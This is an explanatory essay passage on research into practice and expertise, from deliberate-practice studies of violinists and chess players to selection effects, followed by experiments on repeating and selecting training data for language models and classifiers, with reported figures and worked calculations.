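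|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | over 10,000 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | about 7,800 |
| Future music teachers | 3,420 | about 4,600 |

The more accomplished groups had practised more, as the theory predicted. But the totals include all solitary practice, and the researchers do not seem to have asked how much of it a teacher had designed.

The totals also depend on memory. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, report a correlation of 0.74 between the violinists' estimates of their current practice and their diaries. All three groups overestimated their practice by a similar amount. The diaries covered only current practice, so they could not be used to check what students in their twenties remembered about practising at age eight.

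### The 10,000-hour rule

Malcolm Gladwell's 2008 book *Outliers* turned the Berlin result into a rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice. In the study, ten students had averaged roughly that much practice by age 20. Brooke Macnamara points out in Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best* that they were not yet world-class performers.

Individual totals also varied widely around the average. Ericsson later gave a 95% interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best group by age 18, so some of its members had probably practised less than the average "good" violinist. In Gobet and Campitelli's study of a Buenos Aires chess club, players reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to become masters.

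Ericsson and Harwell reject the 10,000-hour rule. They say nothing special happens at that point, that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours, and that Gladwell counted public performances and paid work as practice. But Ericsson had helped to spread the number. In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, he and his co-authors wrote that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions.

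Practice can also preserve a skill without improving it. Krampe and Ericsson found that older expert pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, but did no better on tests of musical skill. Ericsson and Harwell explain that after graduating, the older pianists had practised mostly to maintain the skills they already had. Those who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week matched the young experts, so revisiting familiar skills seems to have kept them stable for decades.

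### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants to estimate how much of the variance in performance is associated with differences in deliberate practice.

Researchers square the correlation between practice and rating to find the share of the variance in ratings that practice accounts for. Among 90 members of the Buenos Aires chess club, the correlation between hours of practice and chess rating was 0.42, which squares to about 0.18, or 18%. Suppose the players' ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, and so a variance of 40,000. Guessing the average rating for every player would typically be off by about 200 points. Using each player's practice hours to predict their rating removes about 18% of the variance and leaves about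 32,900, so the typical error falls to √32,900, or about 181 points.

A player whose practice is one standard deviation above average has a predicted rating 84 points (0.42 × 200) higher than the average player's. Practice can therefore be associated with a noticeable difference in skill even when it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

The share depended strongly on the field. The three researchers revised their figures slightly in a *Corrigendum* (2018).

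| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

These figures compare different people and don't show how much one person gains by practising. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, mention a student who could repeat about 7 random digits from memory at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If a hundred students had all trained for exactly 200 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none could have done so well without it.

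Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in those that used questionnaires and 5% in those that kept a log. If people's memories contained only random errors, the more accurate logs should have produced a stronger correlation. The opposite result suggests that successful people may overestimate their past practice more than others do. But the log studies may also have differed in other ways, such as the activities they covered.

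### A second group of violinists

Macnamara and Maitra repeated the Berlin study in Cleveland with 39 violinists, 13 in each group, and registered their analysis in advance. The interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know there were groups. In Berlin, the participants knew the purpose of the study before their interviews, which could have influenced their estimates.

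| Group | Hours alone by age 18 | Hours of teacher-designed practice by age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good violinists | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The less accomplished violinists had again practised much less than the others. But the best violinists had practised slightly less than the good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice alone explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in Berlin.

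The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the Berlin figure treats the best and good violinists as one group. Doing the same with the Cleveland averages lowers 26% to about 24%, so the grouping does not explain the gap. Chance might explain it, since the 95% confidence interval for the Cleveland figure runs from 3% to 44%.

The Cleveland students had also entered far more competitions, and may have been more advanced overall. Hours of practice could matter less among people who have all practised a lot. In a later analysis of sports by Macnamara and her colleagues, practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes.

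### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and Harwell object that the 2014 analysis mostly measured activities other than deliberate practice. They define deliberate practice as requiring a qualified teacher, who must identify what a particular student can improve and choose an exercise that gives immediate feedback. The student must be able to imagine the desired result and try repeatedly to get closer to it. They call similar work without a teacher's regular guidance "purposeful practice" and simply playing the game or doing the job "naïve practice."

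The 2014 analysis included hours nursing students spent in lectures, and one of its sports studies counted hours spent watching the sport on television. Neither seems to be work on a specific weakness, and even solo practice may not be. When researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising an instrument, the children played through the piece a few times without noticing their mistakes and hardly improved.

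Ericsson and Harwell removed the studies that did not measure deliberate or purposeful practice, or did not measure performance properly. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance. Correcting for measurement error raised the figure to 61%.

The correction divides the observed share by the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice, and their result implies about 0.8 for performance: 0.29 / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.60. In an earlier analysis, Hambrick and colleagues had assumed 0.8 for remembered practice, citing Ericsson's own writings. That value lowers the 61% to about 46%. Whether practice explains more than half of the variance therefore depends on how well people are assumed to remember it. If successful people exaggerate their practice, the correction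 increases the resulting error, because it treats all errors as random.

Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the definition. In 1998 he wrote that performers could design deliberate practice themselves, but later he sometimes said that a teacher had to design it. In response to the 2014 analysis, he rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including a study of darts players that he had co-written and cited as evidence for deliberate practice. The strict definition would also count against the Berlin study if its researchers did not ask who had designed the practice. In the Cleveland study, where the researchers did ask, teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, no more than practice alone.

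The critics are right that a theory is hard to test if its central term keeps changing. But Ericsson and Harwell's point that an hour of targeted work differs from an hour of play doesn't depend on their definition. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) studied 178 chess players and found that the relationship between practice and performance depended on the quality of the practice and how far it was tailored to the player.

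Newer evidence comes from Chess.com, which records what its users do and when, so researchers don't have to rely on players' memories of their practice. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* followed 44,213 players. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the same amount of time. However, the players chose their own activities, and those who chose to train may have been more determined to improve.

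### Young stars and world-class adults

Hambrick and Macnamara later joined Güllich, Barth and colleagues in a review of people at the very top of their fields. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025) combined 19 data sets covering 34,839 adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers.

Top young performers tended to have started early, specialised in one discipline and progressed quickly. World-class adults had usually practised a wider range of disciplines and progressed more slowly at first than adults just below their level. The athletes among them had typically played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. In science, Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own discipline than winners of national awards. The differences were moderate, with effect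 sizes between 0.39 and 0.58.

In chess, the players ranked in the world's top three over a recent ten-year period had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth. At age 14, however, the top-three players had been rated 62 points lower than the other group. This comparison involved only 24 players.

Güllich and colleagues also report that nearly 90% of international junior and senior athletes are different people. Early success may still matter, however. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors. According to the review, 18% of international juniors later compete internationally as adults, and 28% of international adults were once international juniors. At those rates, 180 of the 1,000 juniors would become international adults, out of about 643 in total. The other 463 would come from the 99,000 who had not competed internationally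 as juniors.

Of the 1,463 athletes who reached the junior or adult level, only 180 (about 12%) reached both. Yet a junior star has an 18% chance of reaching the adult level, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else. Most champions come from the second group because it is so much larger.

The review's comparison of children's test scores with adult earnings needs similar care. It finds that the top 1% of children and the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large, so the two groups would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

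Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons why a broad start might help. Trying several disciplines could help people find one that suits them, make them better learners, or reduce the risk of injury and burnout. They recommend that a young footballer, for instance, spend two sessions a week on another sport.

### How selection can reverse a correlation

The recommendation assumes that a broad start and slower early progress helped people become world-class, or at least did not hold them back. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes an objection from Michel Nivard. He argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that the correlation turns negative only because the researchers studied an elite group.

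Two independent dice can show how this happens. One gives a child's early performance and the other gives their later development. Adult performance equals the early score plus three times the later score, so a good start helps. But people enter the study only if their two scores add up to at least ten, perhaps because an early reputation helps them win funding or a prize nomination.

| Early score | Later scores that qualify | Adult performance | Average |
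|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 22 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 20 or 23 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 4, 5 or 6 | 18, 21 or 24 | 21 |

Each extra early point raises adult performance by one point in the whole population, but goes with a half-point drop among the people in the study. This is because people with a weaker start needed outstanding later development to qualify for the study, while those with a strong start could qualify without it.

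Selection does not always have this effect. If the study admitted everyone with an adult performance of at least 20, whatever their early score, early and adult performance would still rise together, but only about half as steeply. Researchers therefore need to know how people entered a sample before they can interpret a negative correlation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations and long-term records of chess players and athletes. The patterns changed with who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

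Güllich and colleagues argued that their results were not a statistical artefact, because neither the limited variation among top performers nor the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme fits a negative relationship. This does not answer Nivard's objection, because the selection he describes can produce a negative relationship. Güllich and colleagues' finding that most adult champions were not junior stars still stands. Their advice to practise more widely needs better evidence, ideally from youth academies that randomly assign some children to a second sport.

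Selection can also hide a real influence. Height may hardly predict success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes this objection to Ericsson's claim that ability matters little, since studies of experts leave out most of the general population.

### Practice and persistence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued in 1996 that practice may go with success because people stop doing what they do badly. For example, two children might start the violin at six. One improves quickly, enjoys the praise and practises more each year, while the other struggles and quits at twelve. By 20, the first has far more hours of practice and far more skill, but much of that practice came from the early improvement. A study of conservatory students would not include the second child.

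Researchers can separate the effects of practice from those of persistence by assigning what each person practises, as they do in experiments on practice tests, but such experiments rarely last longer than a school year. They also mostly test knowledge of facts and texts, whereas a violinist needs fine control of movement and a chess player must choose a good move under time pressure. We can infer little from the hours it takes to master either skill about how often someone should return to an explanation, such as why the sky is blue.

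The studies of education in the 2014 analysis come closest to that question, and practice explained only 4% of the variance in them. Many compared students' reported hours of study with their grades, so an hour of rereading counted the same as an hour of recall, although the two can lead to very different results a week later.

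## Training experiments that repeat the same data

Researchers can train two identical copies of a model, which they can't do with people, and vary only how often each copy sees the same text. They then measure each copy's loss on held-out text, which neither has trained on. A model has memorized its training text when it can predict that text almost perfectly, and it generalizes when it also predicts new text well. It is overfitting if further training improves its predictions of the training text but worsens its predictions of new text.

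Developers of language models used to limit this risk by training on most text only once. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold. Developers therefore increasingly have to reuse text.

### Early warnings and the four-epoch rule

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small sample that appeared many times. When the sample appeared about 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text almost as badly as an ordinary model with 340 million.

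The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repetitions. Repeating a large sample a few times or a tiny one many thousands of times did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a sample between these extremes is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found the same pattern with newer data and more typical amounts of training. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when a sample of 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. Across the models, the worst cases raised the loss by only 1% to 4%. But loss falls so slowly with extra training that the largest model ended up no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. The 67% estimate is uncertain because it depends on a curve fitted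 to just six models.

A developer who is short of text would more likely repeat all of it a few times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this with more than 400 training runs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times (four epochs) had only 0.5% higher loss than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. This result became the widely cited rule that training on the same text for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text.

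Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for the value of further epochs. If a model trains on *U* different tokens and then repeats them *r* times, the training is worth as much as one pass over

*U* + 15*U*(1 − *e*^(−*r*/15))

fresh tokens. Four epochs (*r* = 3) are then worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and 40 epochs are worth 14.9. However many epochs the model trains for, they are never worth more than 16.

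### What a repeated token is worth

The formula can't describe harmful repetition, because it never gives an additional epoch a negative value. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that its loss began to rise after too many epochs. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues also saw such failures but excluded most of them when fitting the formula.

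Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided this problem by comparing each run on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. Suppose a model trained four times on the same one billion tokens performs as well as one trained once on 3.4 billion different tokens. The three billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token on average.

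In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts this point at about 25 epochs. Some of the difference may arise because Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models with at most 361 million parameters and none of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

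The best number of epochs also depends on the size of the model. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same one billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with two billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed close to four. They found that the cost of repetition, compared with fresh text, grows roughly in proportion to

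(number of epochs − 1) × parameters / different tokens.

The formula gives a small value for four epochs over a large body of text and an enormous one for hundreds of epochs over a tiny sample, which helps reconcile the earlier findings. But it greatly overstates the damage when only part of the text repeats, so it explains the direction of the 2022 results better than their size.

A developer can't assume that the best number of repetitions for a small model will also be best for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of scarce text with general web text. For one collection of mathematical writing, 16 repetitions gave a lower loss than eight in a model with 50 million parameters. In a model with 520 million parameters, eight repetitions did better than four, and also did better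 than 16 in all twelve pairs of runs, with half as much training as 16.

Better safeguards against overfitting let developers get more from the same text. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages the model from fitting every detail. Their larger models did best with more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With this setting, larger models kept improving on 200 million tokens, where they had previously overfitted. When the researchers also averaged the predictions of several models, they got results that they estimate would otherwise have required about five times as much text.

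Other methods make each repetition slightly different. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that randomly masking parts of the text helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. Chai and Xiong split the text into different tokens each time it is repeated. This was slightly harmful during the first four epochs, but prevented about three quarters of the rise in loss between epochs 4 and 16.

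### Spacing the repetitions

Chai and Xiong also changed the order of the repetitions. In the usual order, the model went through one billion tokens from beginning to end before starting again. In the alternative, it repeated each block of text several times in a row before moving permanently to the next. With the same number of repetitions, the second order raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

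This looks like the spacing effect in people, but recency is probably part of the explanation. A model that never returns to the first block spends the rest of its training on other text. By the end, models trained in this order predicted old text hardly better than new text, so they had probably forgotten most of what they had memorized.

In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how long a model takes to forget text it has trained on. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on web text without repetition, then checked how much better it predicted text from earlier in its training than text it had never seen. Most of the advantage disappeared after another one to five billion tokens. It faded at the same rate whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens or 500 billion.

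Zuo and colleagues propose waiting until a model has begun to forget a text before repeating it. In one run, with four billion tokens between repetitions, the loss fell as fast as on fresh text. They also trained a model on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, adding different amounts of web text to lengthen each epoch.

| Tokens per epoch | Epochs before accuracy on mathematics problems peaked |
|---|---|
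| 0.85 billion | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | about 175 |

Doubling the epoch size again, to 3.2 billion tokens, made little further difference. These numbers are far above four, but they mark the point where accuracy stopped rising, even if each later epoch added very little, while Chai and Xiong's mark the point where repeated text had lost half its value compared with fresh text.

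The longer epochs also contained more web text, so the improvement may not come from spacing alone. Adding 50 million tokens of web text to the mathematics raised accuracy greatly, although it barely changed the time between repetitions. Zuo and colleagues call their results preliminary because they tested only one small model and one subject.

### Facts in one wording and in many

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but not whether it can answer questions about what the text says. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested question answering with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's date of birth, university and employer. The researchers trained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked it about the other half.

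When each person had one biography, the model memorized the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Even a larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times could not answer the questions. But when each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five differently worded biographies with the facts in the same order gave 41%, while the same sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

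To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple program to read facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, the program identified the employer about 2% of the time from the activity just after the person's name, but almost every time from the activity just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the date of birth and the university, so a question that gives only the name leaves out most of the clues.

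If the order keeps changing, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer, so training connects the two directly. In the model trained on five varied biographies, the program could identify all six facts almost perfectly from the name alone. The same mechanism explains an exception among the single biographies. The model answered 33% of questions about the date of birth correctly because the date always came straight after the name.

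Socrates also recommended varied questions after the geometry lesson. He wanted the boy to understand why the answer was true, whereas the model only had to connect a name with a fact.

Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography. Another solution was to include the questions and answers from the start of training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. This gave 86.6% accuracy on the remaining people, even with single biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies for further experiments and also describes varied text as crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorize.

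The biography experiments trained models from scratch only on text about invented people. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) instead resumed training OLMo, an existing model with seven billion parameters, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training updates apart. Others appeared equally often but were reworded each time.

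After each appearance, the model gave the correct phrase a higher probability, which then fell as training continued on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly, much like Ebbinghaus's savings. Identical passages produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 updates the two were about level. Paraphrasing therefore made much less difference than in the biography experiments, perhaps because OLMo had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text and only had to complete sentences in the test.

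A model's memory of a fact builds up only if the fact reappears before the previous gain has disappeared. Suppose each appearance adds one unit of strength to the memory, and 40% of the accumulated strength is lost before the next appearance. The strength just after each appearance is then 1, 1.6, 1.96 and so on, approaching 2.5. If the model loses everything between appearances, the strength never rises above 1, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models are poor at obscure facts, which appear too rarely in their training text. They did not vary the interval between appearances, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

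The two groups measured different things, so this result need not contradict Zuo's advice to let a model forget a text before repeating it. A model that returns to a forgotten mathematics problem can practise a method that also works on many other problems. Few other texts reinforce the name of an invented Martian leader, so forgetting it undoes most of the earlier training.

### Repeating worked solutions

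In the pre-training experiments, repeated text was at best about as good as fresh text. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a case in which repetition was much better. They fine-tuned three pre-trained models on worked solutions to mathematics, programming and other tasks. Another model had written these solutions, reasoning step by step, often for thousands of tokens, before giving its answer.

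The researchers trained each model for 51,200 updates with one solution per update, so a model could train on 51,200 solutions once, 1,600 solutions 32 times, or any combination with the same total. They then tested it on two years of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy on these tests. The last column gives the share of tokens in the training solutions that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly, a measure of memorization.

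| Epochs | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Tokens memorized by Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 15% | 8% | 76% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 28% | 25% | 22% | 84% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 33% | 29% | 92% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 39% | 38% | 26% | 98% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 36% | 23% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38% | 30% | 12% | 100% |

The researchers chose the step size that worked best for a single epoch, so the tuning did not favour repetition. Accuracy stopped improving once a model had memorized nearly all its training solutions. Olmo3-7B then stayed about level, while both Qwen models declined, the smaller one more steeply. Because more epochs always meant fewer different solutions, the decline could come from too much repetition or too little variety.

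The models were overfitting badly by the usual measure, loss on held-out data. Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out worked solutions rose even as its accuracy on the tests more than doubled. Repetition also damaged its general knowledge less than a single pass over more solutions did.

Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers. The researchers stopped each answer after 30,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had no conclusion. After one epoch, only 24% of the answers reached a conclusion, so accuracy could hardly have been higher than that. After 32 epochs, about 89% reached a conclusion.

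On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its answers after one epoch of training, and 43% of those were correct. After 16 epochs it finished 99%, and 41% were correct. Repetition therefore tripled the overall score, from 13% to 40%, without making the finished answers more accurate. However, the model trained for one epoch may have finished mainly the easier questions. The model trained for 16 epochs finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right. That is about 39% of the additional answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the higher score did not come only from ending answers sooner.

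Whether the solutions were correct also mattered little. In a smaller experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions with either right or wrong final answers. The model trained on wrong answers scored 40% on the 2024 AIME problems, 33% on the 2025 problems and 29% on GPQA, compared with 37%, 34% and 23% for the model trained on right answers.

If the model had mainly been learning facts from the solutions, those with wrong answers should have done more harm. But such solutions can still contain many correct steps, and the researchers note that they probably came from harder problems, which may have taught the model more.

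The quality of the solutions made a difference in longer training. With 6,400 updates, Olmo3-7B reached at best 22% with solutions from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 26% with solutions from a model with eight billion. With 25,600 updates, the best results were 21% and 36%. Repetition helped with both sets of solutions, but the model needed the better set to keep improving with longer training.

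Repetition may therefore have taught the model to reason through a problem and then commit to an answer, more than it added new knowledge. Kopiczko and colleagues similarly suggest that it brought out abilities the models already had from pre-training, but they regard the cause as an open problem. Researchers could investigate by interrupting the model trained for one epoch before it reaches the token limit and making it answer. If its accuracy then rose to about 39%, the main benefit of repetition would have been teaching models to finish.

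## Training experiments that select hard or forgotten examples

Kopiczko and colleagues trained their models on every worked solution equally often, including those the models had already memorized. A student with flashcards would probably set aside the easy ones and practise those they keep getting wrong. Engineers have tried versions of this selective practice since the 1990s, but it works less reliably than one might expect.

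### Training more on mistakes

In 1995, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, which combines many simple rules into one accurate classifier. Suppose a program has to separate spam from ordinary mail, and each of ten training emails starts with a weight of 0.1. The first rule, perhaps that any message mentioning a prize is spam, misclassifies three emails, so its error *ε* is 0.3. AdaBoost divides the weight of each misclassified email by 2*ε* and the weight of each other email by 2(1 − *ε*). This raises the three misclassified emails to 0.167 each and lowers the other seven to 0.071 each. The three now carry half the total weight, so the next rule has to do better on them. The final classifier takes a weighted vote of all the rules, in which more accurate rules count for more.

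If three rules in a row misclassified the same email, each with an error of 0.3, that email would end up with 46% of the weight. This helps if the email is an unusual piece of spam, but does harm if someone mislabeled it.

Hard-example mining changes which examples a model trains on. Researchers building face detectors in the 1990s had far more pictures without faces than they could use, and most were too easy to teach the detector anything. They trained a detector, ran it on pictures without faces, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again. A newer version, called hardest-first selection, chooses examples during training. The program draws a large group of candidates, computes the loss on each and updates the model only on those with the highest loss.

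These methods use a model's errors at one moment, so they can't distinguish an example the model has never learned from one it learned and then forgot.

### Counting how often a model forgets

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) followed individual examples through training. They counted a forgetting event each time a model misclassified an example it had classified correctly the time before. A picture with the results wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right has two forgetting events.

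One of the data sets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs. In all five training runs, the model never forgot 31% of them once it had learned them. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the share was 92%. The number of times the model forgot each picture correlated at 0.89 between runs, so it depends much more on the picture than on chance.

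The models forgot these pictures through a small-scale form of catastrophic forgetting. They were still training on the same task, but an update on one batch can undo what a model learned from another.

Pictures that a model never forgets seem to add little. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures that the model forgot least often, retrained it from scratch and got about the same accuracy on new pictures. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed pictures at random. In another test, they removed 5,000 pictures at a time. Accuracy generally fell more when they removed pictures the model had forgotten more often, but the drop was smaller again for the most forgotten pictures. Some of those may have been making the model worse.

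Wrong labels are a likely reason. When the researchers randomly changed the labels of 20% of the pictures, the mislabelled ones were among the most forgotten, and none belonged to the never-forgotten group. A frequently forgotten picture can therefore be either valuable or mislabelled. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a later measure that is closer to the interference test of stable knowledge. Researchers train a model on one part of the data, then train it on another part and record when it forgets each example from the first.

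### When the hardest examples are wrong

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures, five of them mislabelled, and the model updates on five pictures at a time. If the program chooses pictures at random, a mislabelled one appears on average once every four updates. If it chooses the hardest pictures, meaning those with the highest loss, it selects the five mislabelled ones for every update once the model fits the other 95. The model may then memorize the wrong labels and start misclassifying similar pictures that it used to get right.

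Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed selecting the examples that a model can still learn. They first train a reference model on separate data and record its loss on each candidate. The candidate's reducible loss is the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss. These invented values show how it works:

| Picture | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
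|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, already learned | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Cat in an unusual pose | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Hardest-first selection would choose the mislabelled cat. Selection by reducible loss favours the cat in an unusual pose, because the reference model learned to recognise such pictures from other examples, but those examples don't help it predict a wrong label. If the current model later forgets the typical cat, its loss on that picture rises and the program can select the picture again.

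Mindermann and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing examples on several sets of pictures. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and Clothing-1M contains about a million pictures with unreliable labels from the web. The table gives the final accuracy on new pictures.

| Training pictures | Hardest first | Random | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
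| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels changed | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels changed | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Hardest-first selection slightly beat random selection on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, but its performance collapsed when a tenth of the labels were wrong. It also did badly on the original CIFAR-100, so wrong labels are not the only problem. In a separate test, Mindermann and colleagues found that hardest-first selection chose too many pictures from rare categories, which seldom appear in the final test.

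In the CIFAR experiments, reducible loss had an advantage over random selection because its reference model had trained on a half of the data that random selection never used. But the speed-ups were similar when the researchers gave it no extra data and instead trained two reference models, one on each half, and used each to score the half it had not seen.

The method also takes more computation per update. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of extra computation: training the reference model, scoring the whole training set with it, and scoring candidates with the current model during training. Mindermann and colleagues kept one candidate in ten. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so each update takes 1 + 10/3, or about 4.3, times the usual computation, not counting the reference model. On Clothing-1M, their models needed on average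 18 times fewer updates than with random selection, but only 2.7 times less total computation. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) also counts the separate reference model as a drawback and replaces it with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

### Selection in language models

Later tests on language models have given mixed results. In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training TinyLlama on five billion tokens of web text. They compared random selection with their own method and with RHO-1, which applies reducible loss to individual tokens. The mathematics scores below are averages over nine tests. The general scores are averages over eight tests and come from a separate experiment with more varied text.

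| Training text | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.4% | 49.6% |
| All five billion tokens | 16.7% | 49.7% |
| Three billion tokens, chosen at random | 14.7% | 49.6% |
| Three billion, chosen by reducible loss | 25.7% | 50.7% |
| Three billion, with an updated reference model | 29.7% | 51.9% |

The gain in mathematics is large, but part of it may not come from choosing learnable tokens. The reference model had trained on mathematics problems with solutions, which resemble the tests much more than web pages do, so its scores also indicated what kind of text would help. None of the models in the table trained directly on those solutions, so the table doesn't show whether selection is better than adding them to the training text. In the general experiment, selection by reducible loss beat random selection by only about one point.

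Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed reference model becomes outdated. After about 1,000 updates, TinyLlama had caught up with it on many tokens, so the reducible losses clustered around zero and no longer separated useful tokens from useless ones. Their method builds a new reference model every 1,000 updates by copying the current model and briefly training the copy on the target data as well.

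Selection can also discard useful examples. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on batches of 128 examples. Training on the whole batch gave an average score of 54.2% on four tests. Training on only half of each batch gave 52.6% with random selection, 52.8% with hardest-first and 53.7% with reducible loss. Reducible loss avoided most of the drop seen with random selection, but using all the examples was still better.

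The new method reached 56.5% with half of each batch. It favours examples whose gradients point in a direction shared by the rest of the batch. A mislabelled example tends to pull the parameters in a different direction, so the method gives it low priority without needing a reference model. An earlier method that also rewards variety within the batch reached 56.0%.

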